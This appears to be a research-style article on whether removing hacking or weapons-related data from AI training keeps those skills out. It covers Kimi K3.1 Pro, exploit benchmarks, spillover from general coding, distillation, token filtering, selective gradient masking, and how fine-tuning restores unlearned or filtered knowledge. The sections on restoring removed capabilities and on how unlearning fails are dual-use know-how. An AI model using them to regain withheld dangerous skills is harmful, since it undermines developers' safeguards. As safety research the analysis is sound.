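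Two reinforcement-learning runs on identical data can produce models whose scores differ by a few points, and Moonshot appears to have compared one filtered checkpoint with one unfiltered checkpoint. The Indian Express describes the unfiltered model only as a similar version. It is not clear whether Moonshot replaced the tasks it removed or trained on fewer. If it trained on fewer, the released model might be slightly weaker at everything.

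It is still more likely than not that the removal reduced the skill, since the difference goes in the expected direction and practice at a task usually helps. A larger test, such as ExploitGym with its 869 flaws, would give a much better estimate of the size of the reduction. The released K3.1 Pro scores 20.7% there, which leaves plenty of room for a stronger version to do better, and with that many problems a gap of about four points would be hard to attribute to chance. Moonshot would only have to run the unfiltered version on it.

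### Where the other 47.7 points came from

Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, reports that Moonshot's team attributed the rise to better general coding data, which improved hacking along with everything else. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Opus 5. Colville concludes that filtering slows gains in hacking ability but doesn't stop them while general coding keeps improving.

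K3.1 Pro was more capable than K3 overall. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete realistic jobs at a command line, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro 65.7%, according to kv.by. Its score on a broad index of model ability, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, rose by 11 points to 55. IT之家 reports that the model also ran commands much more reliably in real users' sessions, going from below the average of the models in the comparison to well above it. Writing an exploit involves a lot of command-line work, so at least some of this improvement probably carried over. The gain was smaller on Moonshot's internal test of long coding jobs, where the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

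But the 47.7 points aren't a clean measure of spillover from general training, because Moonshot has reported no version of K3 that went through the same removal and could serve as a control. K3 may have learned a good deal about exploits in pretraining that it couldn't put to use. If so, better post-training could have brought out that knowledge without teaching the model anything new about hacking. IT之家 also reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts of the network that relate different pieces of text to each other, so the two models differ in more than their training data.

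Some hacking material probably also got past the removal, because many tasks fall between security and general coding. Repairing a memory error in a C program is ordinary maintenance, but it requires understanding how the memory gets corrupted, which is also the starting point for many exploits. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and if they included many such repairs, part of the 47.7 points came from practice that a stricter filter would have removed. The strictness of Moonshot's filter is unknown, so 9.5 points may not be the most that data removal can achieve.

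### Outside tests

Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 4 November, and other organisations have since published hacking-related scores for the model.

Colville reports that Artificial Analysis found K3.1 Pro to be the strongest open-weight model on its cyber benchmarks and noted that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, it refused no questions on safety grounds. This affects how to interpret all of K3.1 Pro's scores, because frequent refusals can make a model look weaker than it is. It also suggests that refusal training will do little to hinder people who use the model for security work.

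The ranking is weak evidence about exploit writing, however, because Artificial Analysis (2026) built its Cyber Index around defence and does not ask any model for a working exploit. The index combines three sets of tasks. In the first, the model audits an open-source project for a flaw in a described area and patches it without breaking anything. In the second, it looks for flaws that expert reviewers have already confirmed. In the third, it finds, reproduces and patches memory errors in C and C++ programs. As with Opus 5, strong results at finding flaws do not rule out a real weakness in writing exploits.

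On 24 November, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published exploit scores for K3.1 Pro in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), in a table comparing its new model with others. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores for K3.1 Pro match Moonshot's to the decimal, so Cognition may have copied them. But it seems to have run at least some of ExploitGym itself, since it also plots the number of problems K3.1 Pro solves against hours elapsed.

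| Test | K3.1 Pro | SWE-2.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench v2 (finding and patching) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 80.0 | 31.1 | 91 |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw exploited | 20.7 | 27.3 | 15.9 | 34.5 |
| ExploitGym, solved by any route | 29.3 | 44.8 | 30.4 | – |

DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, xdev-bench-hard, but less than half as high on ExploitBench, which is a reason for caution about Moonshot's test. Whether K3.1 Pro is the best open model at writing exploits therefore depends on the test. On ExploitBench, it leads the other open models by a wide margin, with GLM-5.3 next at 54.4. The two ExploitGym rows differ because a model sometimes gets in by a route other than the flaw it was given. For K3.1 Pro, this accounts for 8.6 points, almost a third of its successes. A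 test that only checks whether the model's code ran could overrate K3.1 Pro for the same reason.

SWE-2.1 is the closest thing to a second experiment. Cognition trained it from K3 by reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but Cognition included cybersecurity tasks and Moonshot removed them. SWE-2.1 scores higher on all the hacking tests, by 2.3 points at finding and patching flaws, 5.3 on ExploitBench and 6.6 on the stricter ExploitGym measure. K3.1 Pro would need to solve about a third more problems on that last measure to match it. As with the Opus models, the model without cyber training is furthest behind at exploitation.

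The comparison is loose because different companies trained the two models, using different methods and amounts of computing power. SWE-2.1 scores twice as high as K3.1 Pro on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 but about ten points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1, so neither model is clearly stronger overall. Cognition says that training SWE-2.1 for general intelligence and long tasks also improved its cybersecurity skills. Still, SWE-2.1's lead is what one would expect if removing the hacking data from K3.1 Pro had a real but moderate effect.

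Two closed models still score more than twice as high as K3.1 Pro on ExploitGym, though the companies may have used different time limits. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for security work, scores 48.5%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54.8% with its guardrails off, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

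Government testers could check whether the improvement holds on tests that Moonshot did not design. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Running the same tests on K3.1 Pro would give a directly comparable result.

### Could someone train the skill back in?

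Moonshot does not say in its announcement whether fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) would restore the capability lost when the hacking data was removed. For an open model, this matters at least as much as the 9.5 points, because anyone with the weights can try fine-tuning it. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence permits users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model.

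K3.1 Pro's size offers some protection against misuse. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. No ordinary computer can run a model that large, and retraining it takes far more hardware than running it. A lone criminal probably couldn't afford to retrain it, but a state or a well-funded company could.

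Cognition has already done something similar with K3. It trained both SWE-2 and its successor, SWE-2.1, from K3, and the score on ExploitGym rose from 12.1% to 27.3% between the two. Not all of that gain came from the cybersecurity tasks, and Moonshot had not removed hacking data from K3. But the result shows that an outside company can take this family of models well past K3.1 Pro's level at exploit writing, starting from weights Moonshot released months earlier.

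## Why does a withheld skill come back as a model improves?

Anthropic and Moonshot both attribute the rise in their models' hacking ability to better general training. A withheld skill could return because hacking shares many skills with ordinary programming, or because some hacking material remains in the training data. A model could also use scattered hints to infer what the developer removed, or learn it from a stronger model's outputs.

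### Skills that hacking shares with programming

A programmer repairing software reads unfamiliar code, guesses why it fails, runs it, reads the output and tries again. An attacker does much the same until the last stages, so training that makes a model better at repair will also help it with most of an attack.

Small improvements add up over a long task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and the model completes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time:

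0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If general training raises the model's reliability to 97% per step, the attack succeeds 54% of the time:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The success rate has more than quadrupled without a single lesson in hacking.

Now add one specialised step, such as escaping a browser's sandbox, that works only 20% of the time. The total falls to 11%:

0.54 × 0.20 ≈ 0.11

If the model succeeds at the specialised step only 20% of the time, its success rate on the whole task cannot exceed 20%, however reliable it becomes at everything else. Repeated attempts can partly make up for this. If the model can try the specialised step five times, its chance of succeeding at least once is 67%.

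| Reliability of each ordinary step | 20 ordinary steps | With one specialised step (20%) | With five tries at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| 97% | 54% | 11% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 16% | 55% |

The estimates in the last column are optimistic because they assume that the model notices each failure, that a failed try does no damage, and that the tries are independent. A model that misunderstands a defence will probably misunderstand it all five times.

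An early experiment by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University showed both effects. The researchers tested six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, although Anthropic had not specifically designed it to be better at offensive hacking. This is only weak evidence of spillover, because none of the models completed an attack and Sonnet only managed to steal one file from one network.

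The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's plan of attack into exact commands. With it, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. They could already plan much of an attack but needed help turning the plan into commands.

Anthropic predicted in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that better reasoning might make such toolkits unnecessary. By July 2026, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on about 20 simulated computers. This result fits the prediction but doesn't strictly test it, because the networks differ.

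### Does coding practice carry over to hacking?

Some controlled experiments suggest that a withheld skill does not come back as a model improves. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested SWE-agent-LM, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix software bugs, on three sets of challenges from hacking contests. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the challenges on average, while a general-purpose model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. The paper concludes that skills in debugging and code completion do not transfer to cybersecurity.

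Their own results suggest a narrower conclusion, that the bug-fixing practice gave the model no advantage but most of the damage it did was easy to repair. The smaller bug-fixing model often failed to follow instructions at all, which the researchers blamed on overfitting, meaning it had adapted too closely to one kind of task. When they trained both 32-billion-parameter models on the same hacking material, the bug-fixing model reached 26.3% and the general one 27.9%.

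The type of practice matters too. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) examines which kinds of training help a coding agent with unfamiliar software problems. Practice at writing short, self-contained scripts transferred poorly, and helped less than practice at writing documentation, a simple job that requires the model to explore a whole codebase. Longer and more complex training tasks also transferred better. The experiments used 50 fairly easy bug-fixing problems and no hacking, but an attacker also has to explore a large codebase and work through a long task.

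The training method may also affect how much training on one skill improves others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites a comparison by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning preserved more general ability than training on worked examples, at least on tasks completed in a single exchange. Companies like Anthropic and Moonshot use reinforcement learning across many kinds of work, so this spillover is probably stronger in their models than in a small model fine-tuned on one job.

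### The missing step

The specialised step in the example has a close real counterpart in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tested nine models on 41 V8 flaws. The table shows the five strongest models, counting the best of three runs on each flaw.

| Model | Some control inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 21 | 18 |
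| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The four publicly available models gained some control inside the sandbox a total of 51 times and got past it twice. They don't seem to have run out of time, since they stalled with widely varying amounts of their budget left. Automatic prompts to keep going made little difference at this stage. With them, Opus 4.7 got past the sandbox once instead of never, and GPT-5.5 did so once instead of twice.

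Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 21 flaws, even though Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to write exploits. Lee and Brumley found that the public models had particular trouble with flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which require reasoning across several stages of optimisation. Mythos Preview succeeded on several kinds of flaw, including some in the compiler. Its success seems to come from better general reasoning rather than a memorised trick, though incidental security practice could have contributed.

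A missing step can therefore hold a model back for a while, and the model can then improve quickly once it learns that step. Opus 5, which nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, may have been partway through that change.

### What a filter leaves behind

Moonshot's filter probably missed some coding tasks that also teach security. Even a strict filter would be hard to apply to ordinary maintenance records, because a patch that adds a missing length check, or a bug report about a crash, points to a weakness that an attacker might use. A developer who removed all such material would lose much of what teaches a model to repair code.

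ExploitBench gives models the patch for each flaw. All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, a stage that Lee and Brumley regard as mostly an exercise in reading the patch. The result gives some idea of how much a patch reveals to a model that has it in front of it, but it is harder to measure how much models learn about security from millions of patches in training.

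A small amount of leftover material may not teach much. Zhuo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on material from hacking contests, which raised its score on challenges designed for high-school students from 60.4% to 73.6%. When they used only a tenth of the training challenges, it scored 58.2%, slightly lower than without the training. On this evidence, a filter that lets through a tenth of the hacking tasks could still remove most of their effect.

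But this result comes from one model on one test, and a tenth of a frontier developer's hacking material could still be a lot. GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases, which suggests that small amounts can matter when a model sees enough text overall.

### Piecing together scattered hints

Even a perfect filter might leave clues to what it removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such clues by itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and hidden places with labels like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. No training example named the hidden place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km from it. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

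They then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. The prompt contained no distances, and the model could not write out its reasoning. It still did consistently better than the baseline and could identify the city as Paris.

In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips, and gave the definition of a mathematical function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers used to compare them. But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures.

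The experiment was easier than recovering a filtered skill would be. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, while real clues would be fewer and mixed in with unrelated text. It also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to work out which familiar city fitted the distances. If pretraining had never mentioned Paris, the model might have inferred a location but would not have known what people ate there. The result is therefore better evidence that models can connect things they know than that they can reconstruct a laboratory finding missing from their training data.

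Newer work extends the idea from facts to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained on descriptions of a fictional German-speaking chatbot answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. In another, models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-taking. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour that they see later.

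A model might likewise turn a description of a hacking technique into an ability to use it. However, the model could already speak German, and none of these experiments involved a long technical task. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and may be better at this kind of inference, but there is still little direct evidence that such inference restores hacking skills.

### Learning from a stronger model

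Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. If those outputs include hacking, the weaker model can learn to hack too. Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on simulated hacking contest runs written by the stronger DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 22.0% to 33.4%, roughly matching DeepSeek-V3's. A developer might also pass on some of the skill unintentionally, because a strong model's solutions to ordinary coding problems demonstrate habits that are useful in an attack.

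Distillation can also fail to transfer a skill. Anthropic's classifiers block many requests for exploits, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get plenty of examples of programming but very few of advanced hacking. The new model could then be weak at hacking even though its developer never tried to withhold anything.

### Why was Kimi K3 so far behind?

Something like that may have happened to Kimi K3. K3 was close to the best American models on general benchmarks. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports that it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

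The hacking results that UK AISI and CAISI published in July 2026 were very different. K3's overall score of 32%, compared with 76% for the leading American models, was based only on ExploitBench. K3 ran its own code on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. If general ability automatically produced hacking ability, the gap should have been much smaller.

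The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for K3's hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most exploits out of the training data. But the accusation is unproven, and the link to the scores is the outlet's inference, not a finding by the two institutes.

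K3 also lagged far behind the frontier in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Classifiers that block hacking requests would not explain that, so K3 may have been weaker overall than its benchmark scores suggested. K3 scored 88.3% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, but scores that high leave little room to tell strong models apart. K3 scored only 13% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. A modest general weakness can have a large effect in a long attack, as in the example above, where a difference of seven percentage points in reliability per step separated a 12% overall success rate from a 54% one.

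K3 looks less unusual next to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly lower on the same general index, at 55.7, and also almost never completed an ExploitBench run. But Anthropic had avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so both models may also have lacked, by design or by accident, practice that the leading American models had.

The testing conditions could account for part of the gap. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they capped each attempt at The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, which may penalise a model that uses many tokens. Lee and Brumley found that test conditions can change results substantially. When prompted to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16.

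However, changing the conditions enabled only one public model to run its own code. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Test conditions are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 20. Refusals don't explain it either, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards.

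The best clue is K3.1 Pro, which had more general post-training but still no hacking data, and scored 74.7 on ExploitBench by Moonshot's figures. K3's score came from a different tester, so the exact increase is uncertain. But if most of it is real, K3 did not need a large supply of exploits from another model to catch up. K3's lower score is then more likely to be mainly due to a general weakness, magnified by the length of the task, than to gaps in distilled data. On that view, K3's general abilities in July were not yet strong enough to get it past the hardest steps.

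### Which skills return easily, and which resist?

Experiments outside hacking suggest, as a rough rule, that training on other subjects improves a skill more when that skill is common in pretraining data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) examines how training on one subject affects performance on others. The model improved considerably at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but only a little at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in pretraining data. Even in mathematics and coding, scores rose much less on the hardest tests than on the easier ones.

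A skill should therefore return easily if the model can work it out from material it already has. It should return less easily if it depends on practice that ordinary work rarely provides, and least easily if it depends on facts that somebody had to observe. Developers could test these predictions by withholding the same material from several generations of a model.

| Skill | What it mainly needs | Prediction under continued withholding |
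|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in ordinary code | Reading code, debugging, many cheap attempts | Returns within about one generation |
| Exploiting well-defended software | The same skills, plus specialised steps | Lags, then rises quickly as reasoning improves |
| Answering questions about rare laboratory findings | Facts missing from the training data | Stays low until someone supplies the facts in a prompt or later training |

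Opus 5 fits the first two predictions so far, though one model is little evidence. The biology prediction needs more care because it concerns missing facts, not the whole subject. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Knowledge-heavy skills can improve quickly when the relevant material remains in the training data.

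The account would be wrong about facts if general training alone made a filtered model steadily better at questions about rare findings. That would suggest models can reconstruct missing knowledge from hints much better than the city experiment implies. The account would be wrong about exploits if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models stayed just as wide for several generations while general ability kept rising. Specialised practice would then matter more than the experience with Mythos Preview and K3.1 Pro suggests, and withholding it would be more useful to a developer.

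## Does knowledge filtered out of pretraining stay out?

Knowledge filtered out of a small model's pretraining data mostly stays out unless someone adds it back. Several groups have trained language models from scratch with and without material on a chosen subject. The filtered models did worse on that subject and about as well on most others. They could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, and further training could restore what the filter had removed. Anthropic has not published this comparison for its Opus models.

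These experiments concern knowledge, mainly of biology and medicine. They are the best evidence so far for the prediction that missing facts come back less easily than hacking skills.

### How much does a filter remove?

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A simple program first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on risky biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. The strict version discarded the rest, while the looser version used a small classifier to check them and restore those that looked harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

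The keyword list caught 98% of the risky documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were risky. Using the list alone would discard a lot of ordinary biology text, so the filter has a second stage.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on the same amount of text. To measure risky knowledge, they used the biology questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had answered them correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

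| Filter | Multiple choice | Options rated separately | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict in pretraining, looser in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Looser throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The two versions of the test give quite different impressions. When the models rated the options separately, all the filtered ones scored close to chance, as if they had learned almost nothing about the subject. On ordinary multiple choice, the model in the third row kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

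(34.0 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) = 0.5

Some of that remaining half probably reflects test-taking skill, since a model that sees all the options can rule out the implausible ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar when one of their attacks raised multiple-choice scores but not scores on the harder version.

The filtered models might also have scored badly because the filter had removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened to remove risky biology. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap stayed the same, so the filtered model did seem to lack the knowledge.

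Most of the increase in the general averages in the last two rows comes from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so it does not show that filtering made the models more capable overall. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9% and the filtered ones scored between 43.2% and 44.8%.

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the company's own pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, so that a filtered model would not do worse simply because it had less training data. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics.

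Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is well outside the stated margins of error, but both models did poorly on the test. Each scored lower than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer. Chen and colleagues give the models' size only as "medium", which makes their result hard to compare with others.

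Chen and colleagues also show how hard it is to predict whether a filter will work. They used documents written by a language model to test six ways of detecting weapons information. The most accurate method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so it rechecked only the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked better. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used to choose the classifier.

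### Why filter tokens instead of documents?

An article on hydroponic farming might contain one sentence about *E. coli*, and a filter that works on whole documents must either remove the article or keep that sentence.

Rathi and Radford measured how common this is. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Only about 23% of the documents in their training set contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but about half the tokens in those were not medical, so it discarded a lot of useful text. It also left medical sentences scattered through the documents it kept.

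A token filter avoids both problems if it can tell from context which words are medical, since "virus" can mean an infection or a computer program. To produce labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used an existing tool that picks out patterns in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model. They marked a token as medical when it strongly activated at least two patterns associated with medicine, and extended the label to neighbouring words to catch whole phrases. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training set.

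The experiments withheld medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model reads the tokens but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the tokens it reads.

One study compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, varying how much text each filter removed. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology.

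The paper's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters and scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects less related to medicine. It also reduced the number of correct answers to open-ended health questions. The paper reports a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

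### Measuring the effect in computing power

Exam scores are not much use for comparing small models, because even an unfiltered small model fails most medical exams. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured how well each model predicted medical text, and converted the result into a "compute slowdown". Let C be the computing power used to train the filtered model, and U the amount an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well:

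slowdown = C / U

For the largest models, token removal produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. If both filtered models trained for 7,000 hours on the same computer, an unfiltered model could match the token-removal model on medical text after one hour and the document-filtered model after about 233 hours.

The slowdown can also be expressed as model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the computing power rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. On that basis, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters:

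1,800 million / √7,000 ≈ 22 million

The document-filtered model corresponds to an ordinary model with about 330 million.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the match at 22 million seems to come from extending the trend line beyond the measured models. The measure also favours token filtering, which directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. The exam results and open-ended answers are fairer tests, and they also show a large effect.

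Filtering became more effective as the models grew. With more computing power, both filtered and unfiltered models got better at medical text, but the filtered ones improved more slowly. This is encouraging for developers of large models, although the largest one tested had 1.8 billion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,500 times as many.

Rathi and Radford also tested imperfect filtering by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove anything remotely suspicious. This somewhat lowers performance on everything else, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

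In the second, they began filtering partway through pretraining. Waiting until 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective. A model evidently learns a good deal about a subject early on and keeps much of it.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Every filter makes mistakes, and a capable model might learn a lot from the few dangerous documents that get through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests selective gradient masking, a method developed with Anthropic and intended to contain such mistakes. It lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

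It relies on how training works. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a small adjustment, called a gradient, for every parameter in the model. Normally it applies them all. Selective gradient masking blocks some of them, depending on the subject of the text:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject. In one experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 2,048 units in the part of the layer that processes each word separately.
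2. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups: clearly about the subject, clearly about something else, and uncertain.
3. When the model trains on text about the subject, the program discards every adjustment outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from that text.
4. When the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
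5. Uncertain text trains the whole model in the usual way.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they learned.

The benefit comes from step 5. Some dangerous text will end up in the uncertain group, and an ordinary filter that kept this group would let the whole model learn from it. With selective gradient masking, the reserved parameters already specialise in the subject, so most of the learning from stray documents happens there too. Shilov and colleagues measured the adjustments and found that text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved parameters, even when the classifier had not labelled it.

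The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some text. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective as the share of unlabelled Spanish rose. Selective gradient masking remained more effective, but it left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

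Next they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared selective gradient masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given level of general knowledge, selective gradient masking left the model knowing less biology than either filter did. The method needed 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

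As models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. These models are tiny by current standards, and Spanish stories are far easier to tell apart from English ones than weapons research is from medicine.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea by confining several dangerous subjects to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. They found evidence that one such model could replace several models, each filtered for a different subject. A developer might then give a vetted virologist a version with the virology module on. The method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

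### Is it easier to restore knowledge that a model once had?

Before researchers tried filtering, many hoped to erase dangerous knowledge from finished models. The WMDP benchmark came out in 2024 with an unlearning method called RMU. RMU retrains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while the model processes other text much as before. Models treated this way do badly on WMDP.

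Deeb and Roger found that year that such methods mostly fail to remove information from a model's weights. Shilov and colleagues cite their study as one of several in which further training brought suppressed information back. According to a survey of such tests by O'Brien and colleagues, Deeb and Roger used at most 628 training examples. Other researchers recovered unlearned knowledge by training on unrelated material or by rephrasing the question.

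Newer experiments compare erased and filtered models directly. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text it took to bring each of their Wikipedia models back to the level of an ordinary model.

| How the model lost its biology | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Erased afterwards with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filtered, related subjects too | 92 million |
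| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Thirteen million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred novels, and 92 million is about seven hundred. Teaching a subject to a model that never learned it takes longer than restoring it in a model that learned it and had it suppressed. The strict filter and selective gradient masking were equally hard to undo, so masking's advantage is that it preserves more of the neighbouring knowledge.

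Rathi and Radford got a less favourable result for document filtering. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, restoring medical knowledge after document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as after RMU, compared with 3 times as much after token masking and 13 times as much after token removal. The document filter may have done poorly because it left so many medical sentences in the training data.

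The erased model initially looked the safest. Its errors in predicting medical text were about three times as large as those of the model with token removal, but they fell steeply within a few steps of further training. A developer who tested both models before release without retraining them would have wrongly picked the erased model.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest test, training their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about risky biology. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by the best existing methods. When the researchers continued training on harmless Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on risky biology did not change.

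O'Brien's models resisted 305 million tokens, while 92 million were enough for Shilov's, but the two teams measured different things. Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicts biology text, which improves as soon as the model picks up the subject's vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, and a model can pick up the vocabulary and style well before it learns those facts.

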